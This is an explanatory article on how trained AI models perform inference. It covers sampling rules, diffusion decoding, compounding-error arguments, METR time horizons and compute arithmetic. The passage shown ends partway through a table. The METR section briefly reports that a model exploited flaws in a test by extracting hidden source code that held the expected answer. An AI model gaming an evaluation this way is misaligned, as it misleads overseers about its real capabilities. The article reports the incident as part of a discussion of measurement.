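# Inference in trained AI models: how outputs are generated and what they cost

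## What inference is and how it differs from training

In machine learning, inference means running a trained model on new input to produce an output. A spam filter performs inference when it scores an incoming email, and a chatbot does so when it composes a reply. Before that, a developer trains the model by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its outputs on a large body of examples are good enough. Inference uses those numbers, normally without changing them. Nearly everything a user sees of an AI system is inference, because a developer trains a given version of a model once and people then run it for as long as it stays in service.

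Running a small model once costs almost nothing, but a large language model can take hundreds or thousands of passes through billions of parameters to produce one reply. This makes inference a substantial expense.

Published definitions mostly agree. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives one for older kinds of model, making predictions by applying a trained model to unlabeled examples, and one for language models, generating a response to a prompt. "Unlabeled" means that nobody has attached the right answer. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a looser version, in which an AI generates outputs from an input and thereby applies what it learnt in training. In symbols, if f is the model's sequence of operations, W its parameters and x an input, inference computes

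y = f(x; W)

and training searches for a good W.

Statisticians use the word "inference" differently, and *Word of the Week Inference and Confidence*, a note on the site Statistics.com, lists this among several clashes in terminology between neighbouring fields. In statistics, inference means estimating a property of a population from a sample. For example, a pollster who finds that 52% of 1,000 voters favour a candidate might infer that the share among all voters is within about three points of that. The closest equivalent in machine learning is training, which also uses data to estimate quantities that summarise where the data came from. Machine-learning inference, which a statistician would call prediction, applies the finished quantities to a single new case.

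European law adds a third sense. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by the fact that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets that phrase to also cover the building phase, in which a system derives a model from data. A lawyer can therefore describe training as part of inference, though an engineer would not. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

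### A classifier worked by hand

Take a spam filter with two inputs. Let x₁ be the number of links in an email, and let x₂ be 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 if not. Suppose training has already settled on the weights w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = −2.0, and on a constant, the bias, of b = −0.2. An email with three links arrives from a known sender. The filter first forms a weighted sum:

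z = (0.9 × 3) + (−2.0 × 1) − 0.2 = 0.5

It then squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 0.62

The filter estimates a 62% chance of spam and, if its threshold is 50%, moves the message to the junk folder. That completes inference for this model, which is called logistic regression. The calculation did not depend on whether the email really was spam. Apart from the sigmoid, it took two multiplications and two additions. Each of these is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, the usual unit for counting computation.

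Now suppose the recipient finds the message and marks it as legitimate. The filter's developer has a label, y = 0, and can take a training step. The step begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the output was from the label. For this kind of model it is the log loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] = −ln(0.38) = 0.97

A confident correct answer would have brought the loss close to zero. The training program next computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. In logistic regression, this is (p − y) times the input that the weight multiplies, or 1.87 for w₁ and 0.62 for both w₂ and the bias. The program multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight or bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values are w₁ = 0.713, w₂ = −2.062 and b = −0.262.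 If the same email goes through again, z is −0.18 and p is 0.45, so the email now reaches the inbox, and the loss is 0.61.

The training step included an inference step. Google describes each iteration of neural-network training as a forward pass, which runs the input through the model and evaluates the loss, followed by a backward pass, which adjusts the parameters. Inference only runs the input through the model. Training also computes the loss and its gradient and updates the parameters, and all three steps depend on the label. If the recipient had never looked in the junk folder, there would have been no loss to compute, and the filter would have kept misfiling similar emails. Although a single email caused the update, the lower w₁ makes links count less toward a spam classification in everybody's mail.

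### From the toy to a language model

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The model's first layer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each integer, and further layers transform these vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers are arranged in repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, processing each token separately.

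Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of trained weights to produce three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. When processing "she" in "Maria put the kettle on because she", a trained layer may give most of the weight to the value from "Maria". Serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that the model need not recompute them.

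After the last block, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Framing LLM Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the typical vocabulary size as 30,000 to 200,000 tokens. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks one token by a sampling rule, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 forward passes, whereas the spam filter needed one.

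These passes usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. Two rates matter for their speed, the number of FLOPs the chip can perform per second and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can read data from its memory. *Framing LLM Inference* uses an example GPU that can perform 990 trillion FLOPs per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 140 billion bytes. Either rate can limit the speed of a pass, depending on how many tokens the chip processes at once.

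Diffusion image generators, like language models, run a network repeatedly with fixed weights, but each round revises the whole image. Inference starts with an array of random noise the size of the image or of a compressed version of it. The network uses the user's text as a guide to estimate how much of the array is noise, and the software removes part of that estimate. It then feeds the result back in, often for tens of rounds. Later rounds can correct earlier errors, whereas a language model ordinarily cannot change a token it has produced. The operator usually sets the number of rounds in advance, while a language model's reply ends when the model generates a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

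### Inference inside training

In reinforcement learning, inference is part of training. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model generates these attempts, called rollouts, as text, and this can take most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over 60 training steps, generation took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the task called for longer chains of reasoning. It also cites earlier measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports an average step of 185 seconds for a model of 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics, with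 generation taking 134 seconds and the weight update about 31.

Generating a rollout is a step in training, but the computation is inference. The same software that serves users produces the rollout, and when generation and updating alternate, the weights stay fixed while the model generates text. Rollouts add two practical requirements. As Iso and colleagues point out, the rollout software needs a fresh copy of the weights after every update. The probabilities it assigns to tokens also have to match those the training program computes, and small numerical discrepancies can prevent this. Neither requirement changes what happens in a forward pass.

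It seems best to treat inference as the name of an operation and training as the name of a process that may contain that operation many times. In group relative policy optimization, a common training method, the model uses inference to attempt the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and, as Gholipour and colleagues note, the group has used its full generation budget without supplying any learning signal. For accounting purposes, the process can matter more than the operation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report, lists synthetic data generation among the things providers must count as training compute, even though a model generates such data by inference.

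### Behaviour that changes while the weights do not

A user pastes in three product reviews labelled A, B and A, with no explanation, then adds a fourth, and the model labels it according to the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. In the notation above, the examples lengthen x but leave W unchanged. They act through attention, since their keys and values are available to every later token. They influence only the rest of that text, and have no effect on another user's request running on the same chip at the same time. When the reply is complete, the serving software frees the memory that held them. The whole process is inference, even though the model has learned something in the everyday sense.

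Memory features and document retrieval use the same mechanism. The software around the model (its harness) saves notes from past conversations, or searches a collection of files, and inserts what it finds into the prompt, so the model again receives a longer x. The assistant as a product may therefore answer the same question differently on Friday than on Monday because its notes have changed, even though the model itself would still assign the same probabilities given an identical full prompt, apart from numerical noise.

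The European Commission explains adaptiveness, a term in the AI Act, as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same inputs may give different results. An assistant with memory arguably meets that description even if its weights never change. However, the Act does not require adaptiveness, so a system that stays fixed after release can still count as AI.

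### Weights that change during use

Test-time training is the hardest case because the weights do change while the model handles a request. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for very long prompts. In an ordinary transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. This version restricts attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens and stores older material in the model's weights.

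A prompt supplies its own labels for this purpose. At every position the model predicts the next token, which is already there in the prompt, and a loss measures how wrong the prediction was. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens the software takes a gradient step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the loss over batch i)

where η is the learning rate. It is the spam filter's update over again. A prompt of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 such updates before the answer begins. Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks change. Attention, embedding and normalization layers stay frozen, because updating them made the preparatory training unstable, and each block that does change has a second, static MLP to protect what the model learned earlier.

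The preparatory training mattered a great deal. Ordinary training optimises weights to work well without further changes, whereas Tandon and colleagues optimised the starting weights, W₀, to work well after the updates. They did this by treating each training text as though it were a user's prompt and optimising the resulting loss. In a small experiment with a model without attention, updating conventionally trained weights was barely better than making no updates, while updating the prepared weights came close to the performance of a model with full attention. At 3 billion parameters, the method's performance kept pace with that of full attention as prompts grew to 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times faster at that length.

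Updating all of a model's parameters would take far more computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one such update over a prompt takes as much computation as generating about 1.2 times as many tokens as the prompt contains, or about 120,000 tokens for a prompt of 100,000. It also notes that each update makes the cached keys and values obsolete, and proposes changing only the matrices that produce queries. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the final matrix of the MLP blocks, so that developers can add the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) computes the change with a direct formula and applies it before the reply begins. The largest model in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) has 1.3 billion parameters.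 That figure and the 3 billion above are much smaller than the 70 billion in the earlier example, so the results do not settle how well the idea works at the size of large commercial models.

These altered weights can partly be seen as a form of working memory. According to Tandon and colleagues, an earlier paper showed that an older form of test-time training reduces to known kinds of attention, including the standard one, under particular choices of learner and update. On that view, an ordinary transformer filling its cache is also fitting a small model to the prompt. In practice, working memory differs from training in how long a change lasts and whom it affects. In Tandon and colleagues' formulation, each text starts again from W₀, so the changes end with the text. A service that carried updated weights from one customer to the next would be training its model on live traffic.

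### What is typical and what is essential

Inference typically uses frozen weights and no correction signal, but neither is essential to it. Test-time training updates the weights during inference, using a loss that falls as the model gets better at predicting the text it is given. This loss treats a false statement in the prompt as a correct answer, just like any other text. Once the model has generated a full batch of its own tokens, the method of Tandon and colleagues takes a gradient step on those too, using the model's output as the label without checking whether it is true.

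In every case above, the model computes its output from the input and from parameters that earlier training produced. The correct output for that input, if there is one, does not enter the computation. Even in test-time training, the model predicts each token before the loss compares that prediction with the real one. Often somebody does have the correct answer. An examiner who runs a model on a benchmark has the answer key, and the checker in reinforcement learning may have one too. A poem or a piece of advice may have no single correct answer. If an answer is wrong, a person or other software has to check the output after it is generated to find that out.

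## How each token is chosen

A language model generates its reply one token per forward pass until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. At each pass, softmax gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and a sampling rule picks one based on them.

Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

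p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the model cannot compute the probabilities for the fifth token until the software has chosen the first four. Picking a token takes almost no time. According to *Framing LLM Inference*, a forward pass involves billions of multiplications, whereas sampling needs one softmax and a random draw. The rule for picking still has a large effect on the text.

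### Temperature and the sampling rules

Most services let the user or developer set a temperature, T, which divides the logits before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
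|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| salty | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| loud | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it more evenly, but the tokens' ranking never changes. As T approaches zero, the probability of "hot" approaches 1. At a temperature of 0, software usually picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. A hosted model can still give different replies to the same prompt at that setting.

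The other common rules discard some tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw a token at random according to those probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. At T = 1 and k = 2, it drops "loud", and the probabilities of "hot" and "salty" rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "hot" and "salty", which total 0.91, and drops "loud". With p = 0.95, it keeps all three. Min-p sampling, the subject of *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.067 and "loud" stays, but a fraction of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.13 and removes "loud".

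The rules differ more with a real vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", one token may hold 99% of the probability, so top-k with k = 50 keeps 49 poor candidates. After "My favourite film is", hundreds of tokens are reasonable, and the same setting excludes good ones. Top-p and min-p adjust how many tokens they keep to the shape of the distribution. If the software applies temperature first, their results also depend on temperature. Top-p at 0.85 then keeps two of the three soup words at T = 1 and only "hot" at T = 0.5.

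Sampling methods discard unlikely tokens because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes an "unreliable tail" of tokens that make no sense in context but still receive some probability. If 99,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, their combined probability is about 1%, and a reply of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates.

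### Why the most probable text is often poor

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, and B has one continuation with probability 0.9. The most probable reply starting with A has a probability of 0.30, and the most probable reply starting with B has 0.36, but greedy decoding picks A. Beam search extends several partial replies at once, so it finds the most probable reply more often.

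The larger problem is that the most probable text is often bad. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) compared generated text with human writing. Rules that maximise probability, and top-k sampling, produced text that was more probable under the model than human text and less varied. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that was less probable than human writing and lower in quality. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, could match the probability of human text if p was set well, and it did best overall on a measure combining human judgement with a statistical test of diversity.

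The most probable outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet a typical run has about 60. Similarly, people sometimes use a less expected word, partly because an entirely predictable sentence gives the reader little information. A greedy rule can also get stuck in a loop, because a phrase that has already appeared twice becomes more likely to appear again and the rule has no randomness to interrupt the repetition. Low temperatures are still reasonable for arithmetic or code, where one answer is right and variety has little value.

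### Filling in many tokens at once

Diffusion language models repeatedly revise a whole block of tokens, much as image generators revise an image, instead of producing one token at a time. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released example, which its developers made by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters.

Generation starts with a "canvas" of 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In each forward pass, the model computes probabilities for all 256 positions, and every position can draw on those to its right as well as its left. The software samples a token for each position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It keeps the tokens at the lowest-entropy positions, up to a fixed total of entropy, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. The loop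 ends when average entropy is very low and the top predictions have stayed the same for two passes in a row, or after 48 passes. It takes about 12 passes on average. The software then freezes the canvas, adds it to the KV cache and starts the next one.

Sampling many positions at once can produce inconsistent text, because each token is drawn independently of the others in the same pass. If a city could be New York or Los Angeles, two positions might be filled with "New" and "Angeles". Later passes can fix this only if the design allows tokens to change. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) contrasts masked diffusion, in which each position is either blank or final, with uniform-state diffusion, which DiffusionGemma uses and which allows any token to be revised. It also reports scores on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. Plain masked diffusion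 scored 0.04. A version that could blank out tokens it had already chosen and sample them again scored 0.66 with 4,096 steps, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

DiffusionGemma generated 1,479 tokens per second on one H100 GPU serving a single user. Gemma 4 generated 204, or 303 with speculative decoding, in which the model checks several quickly drafted tokens per pass. Each diffusion pass took about three times as long as an ordinary pass but yielded nearly 20 tokens. DiffusionGemma scored lower on harder tests, with 69.1% against Gemma 4's 88.3% on AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) and 73.2% against 82.3% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The two were nearly level on GSM8K, which consists of easier word problems. The same DiffusionGemma weights scored 84.2% on AIME when they generated text from left to right, so most of the loss on that test came with the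 switch to diffusion decoding.

The speed advantage depends on the number of simultaneous requests and the number of passes. With around 32 simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model began to produce more tokens in total, although the developers had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma for that load. The small diffusion model in *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reached 1,800 tokens per second with eight passes, but only 450 with the 32 passes used for its main quality results, which was slower than well-optimised autoregressive decoding. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore recommends plotting quality against delay over a range of settings instead of quoting one speed.

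Repetition also occurred during DiffusionGemma's development. Before the last stage of training, with passes capped at 48, the model would often begin with sound reasoning and then start repeating a few tokens. Entropy fell sharply once it was in the loop, so the stopping rule misclassified the repetition as a confident, finished answer.

### Learning from other people's text

During pre-training, the long first stage of training, an autoregressive model predicts each token of an existing text. If it guesses wrong, the next prediction is still based on the correct text. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

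*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) analyses exposure bias as imitation learning, in which a program learns a skill by copying an expert. A program trained only on a good driver's examples has seen few cases of steering back from the kerb, so a small drift can lead to a larger one. If ε is the average error per step over T steps, the total error lies between εT, when errors do not cause further errors, and εT² in the worst case. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the total error at best and quadruples it at worst.

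*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how the feedback could work. Let q be the chance of an error at a step when everything before it is right, and let c be the amount by which earlier errors raise that chance. The chance of failure at step t is then roughly

q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, it grows from 0.1% at the first step to about 0.27% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. These values are only illustrative, since the paper offers the formula as a qualitative approximation and does not fit it to data. Reinforcement learning should reduce c, because the model learns from its own rollouts and is rewarded for recovering from a bad start.

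### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the start-up AMI, has turned this worry into a general case against autoregressive models. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is fully correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has a 0.7% chance. To have a 90% chance of getting a 10,000-token answer right, a model would need an error rate of at most about one in 95,000 tokens. In posts from 2023, reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate but denies that it can remove the problem.

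The arithmetic is right, so any dispute must be about the premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three premises: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error.

The constant rate is plainly unrealistic, since the second half of "Los Angeles" is much easier to predict than the answer to a sum. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an answer into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, and n − k easy ones:

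P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Uneven error rates do not help much by themselves. If errors can occur at only 90 of 1,000 tokens and the expected number of errors is still one, the chance of a perfect answer is still about 37%. That chance falls more slowly with length if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than n, the total number of tokens. An answer twice as long with the same 90 key tokens would still have a 37% chance of being perfect, compared with 14% under LeCun's formula. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k does grow slowly, but their main measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share held at every length, k would grow in proportion to n and the decay would still be exponential. They call their model a synthesis and have not fitted it to a benchmark.

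In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". Whether the formula needs it depends on how e is defined. If e is the chance of an error given that every earlier token was right, the formula follows from the chain rule without assuming independence. If e is an average over all tokens, including those that follow a mistake, clustering can greatly increase the share of error-free answers while making the failures worse. With an average of one error per answer, 37% of answers have no errors if errors are independent. If errors come in bursts of ten, about 90% have none and the rest are very bad.

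The premise that models never recover from an error seems the weakest. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adopts a version of it by measuring an output's distance from a reference text so that later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This measure suits tasks where every token has to be right, but it fits badly where only the final result counts, because a model can write down a wrong sum and correct it a line later. Miranda proposes treating a model as either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track. If a model slips with probability 0.001 per token and recovers with probability 0.02, it is on track about 95% of the time however long the answer gets. Those numbers are invented. Real recovery rates must vary widely, because a coding agent gets a clear signal of an error when its program crashes, while a model that has misremembered a date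 may get none.

### What longer tasks show

If errors compounded quickly and irreversibly, AI systems should do badly on long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures performance on long tasks with a time horizon. It times human experts on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty, and the agent usually finishes faster than a person would.

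METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes", which bears on the premise that a model cannot recover from its mistakes. Citing METR's November update through the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to around 3.6 months.

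Values this high need care. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. The November update added longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) devote a separate section of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to robustness checks. Cheating also complicates measurement. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test, such as by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

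METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's trend imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam bases this on usage data released by OpenAI and Google.

Even taken at face value, the trend is consistent with LeCun's formula. Under (1 − e)ⁿ, success falls to 50% at a length of about 0.69/e, so halving e doubles the horizon. Steady doublings would therefore follow if training keeps cutting the error rate. They do undermine the practical conclusion that long outputs are out of reach. A 50% horizon also gives little information about near-certain success. If the risk of failure were constant per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about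 35 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

GPT-5's results are harder to explain by random errors at a constant rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result in all six. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular tasks the model cannot do, which also limits how much generating many answers can help.

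At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, LeCun still maintained that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He favours the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and is meant to anticipate how they will change. This case against language models depends less on e and n than on what text can teach. In the podcast interview, he argued that most of what small children learn about the physical world, such as how objects fall, is never written down. METR's horizons are mostly for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so they hardly test that claim.

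## The computation and memory one request needs

Each forward pass costs arithmetic, counted in FLOPs, and memory traffic, counted in bytes. A simple rule gives a good estimate of the arithmetic.

### Two FLOPs per parameter

The spam filter needed four FLOPs for its two weights, a multiplication and an addition for each. A language model uses almost all of its weights in the same way. For each token, it multiplies every weight in a matrix by one number and adds the product to a running total. A model that uses N parameters for each token therefore needs

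FLOPs per token ≈ 2N

At two FLOPs per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion FLOPs per token. *Inference Arithmetic*, a technical blog post, applies this rule to Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, and gets 142 trillion FLOPs for a 1,024-token prompt. The post ignores steps such as softmax and normalization because the matrix multiplications in a model of this size take roughly 8,000 times as much arithmetic. The lecture slides *COS597A lec1* also leave out the table that turns tokens into vectors, since the model only looks up a row in it.

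Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this from the backward pass, which adds two multiplications for each weight matrix. One computes the gradient for the matrix's own weights, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. Each takes as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, so the forward pass takes 2N operations per token, the backward pass 4N and the whole training step 6N. Inference therefore overtakes training in total arithmetic once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training.

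Both rules leave out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, because it involves no weights. For every token in the context, each layer multiplies the current query by a key and adds a weighted value to the average. If the model's vectors have length D, each of these operations takes about 2D FLOPs. With L layers and S tokens of context, the total becomes

FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + (4 × L × D × S)

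Llama 70B has 80 layers and vectors of length 8,192, so each token of context adds about 2.6 million FLOPs of attention. At 2,000 tokens, attention adds less than 4% to the 140 billion FLOPs the weights need. Attention and the weights need equal amounts of arithmetic at about 53,000 tokens, and at 128K (131,072) tokens attention needs about 2.5 times as much. How To Scale Your Model gives a general crossover point of 8D, where D is the vector length. That would be about 65,000 tokens here, but Llama 70B has somewhat fewer weights per layer than the formula assumes.

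### Prefill and decode

The whole prompt is available when a request arrives, so the model can process all the prompt's tokens in one forward pass or a few large ones. This phase, called prefill, fills the KV cache with the prompt's keys and values and produces the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The next phase, decode, generates the rest of the reply, normally with one pass per token. Each decode pass takes only the newest token as input and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

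The cache works because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Without a cache, a model generating a 500-token reply to a 2,000-token prompt would process an average of about 2,250 tokens in every pass, or about 1.1 million in total. With the cache, it processes a total of about 2,500.

By the 2N rule, a prompt token and a reply token need the same amount of arithmetic. The reply token takes much longer, however, because the chip must read the weights from memory again for every decode pass.

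### Arithmetic intensity

The arithmetic intensity of an operation is the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

arithmetic intensity = FLOPs / bytes moved

imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from a Belgian research institute, works this out for a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. Multiplying it by a single vector, as in decode, takes 34 million FLOPs and moves about 32 MB, so the intensity is 1. Multiplying it by 4,096 vectors at once, as in the prefill of a long prompt, takes 4,096 times as many FLOPs but moves only three times as many bytes, because the chip can use each weight it has read for every vector. The intensity is then 1,365.

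A chip has a matching ratio, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) gives about 295 FLOPs per byte for NVIDIA's H100 GPU, and imec gives about 280 for the newer B200. An operation with an intensity below the chip's ratio is memory-bound, because data arrive too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. Above that ratio, the arithmetic units limit the speed and the operation is compute-bound. Engineers call this the roofline model because the limit slopes upward and then goes flat on a graph of speed against intensity. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) places decode for a single user at one to two FLOPs per byte, and at an intensity of 1, an H100 can use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

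In prefill with 16-bit weights, the arithmetic intensity roughly equals the number of tokens in the prompt. By this estimate, a prompt of more than about 300 tokens is compute-bound on an H100.

Experiments that change one resource at a time support this account. In *RAPID-Serve*, Masood, Gaur and Jayasena (2026) ran one of Llama 3.1 70B's matrix multiplications on only some of an AMD GPU's compute units. With prefill-sized inputs, it slowed as they removed units, but with inputs the size of a decode step, it ran about as fast on half the units. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that lowering an H200 GPU's clock speed slowed the matrix multiplications in prefill, while memory limited those in decode at any clock speed. Whereas decode leaves compute unused, *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that prefill of a 4K-token prompt left about 97% of the memory bandwidth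 idle on an A100, an older GPU.

There are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025) found in simulations that memory bandwidth matters more for very short prompts, such as 64 tokens, and that decode comes closer to being limited by compute when the chip handles many requests together.

Studies disagree on whether very long prompts make prefill more sensitive to memory bandwidth. *SPAD* found that they do, and *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* shows the arithmetic intensity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model declining beyond about 10,000 tokens. But in the measurements of *HBM Is Not All You Need*, prefill used a smaller share of the bandwidth as prompts grew, falling below 1% at 16K tokens. The difference may come from how the software handles attention scores, whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes them in small pieces and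 never writes the full table to main memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates that, with this method, the arithmetic intensity of attention in prefill keeps rising with prompt length.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs

Llama 70B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Its weights take up 140 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. According to NVIDIA, each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one GPU cannot hold the weights, but a server with eight H100s has 640 GB in total, which is enough.

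NVIDIA's specification also lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second. That peak applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros, which the chip can skip. For ordinary matrices the rate is half that, about 989 trillion. Together, the eight GPUs can perform about 7,900 trillion FLOPs per second and read 26.8 TB per second.

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens and receives a reply of 500. If the GPUs ran at their peak rate, prefill would take

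(2 × 70 billion × 2,000) / 7,900 trillion per second = 0.035 seconds

This ignores attention between tokens, which adds about 2% for a prompt of this length. In decode, the GPUs have to read all the weights once for each token:

140 GB / 26.8 TB per second = 0.0052 seconds

A GPU can read memory and compute at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the minimum time per token. The user can therefore receive at most about 191 tokens per second.

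| | Prefill, 2,000 tokens | Decode, one token | Decode, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
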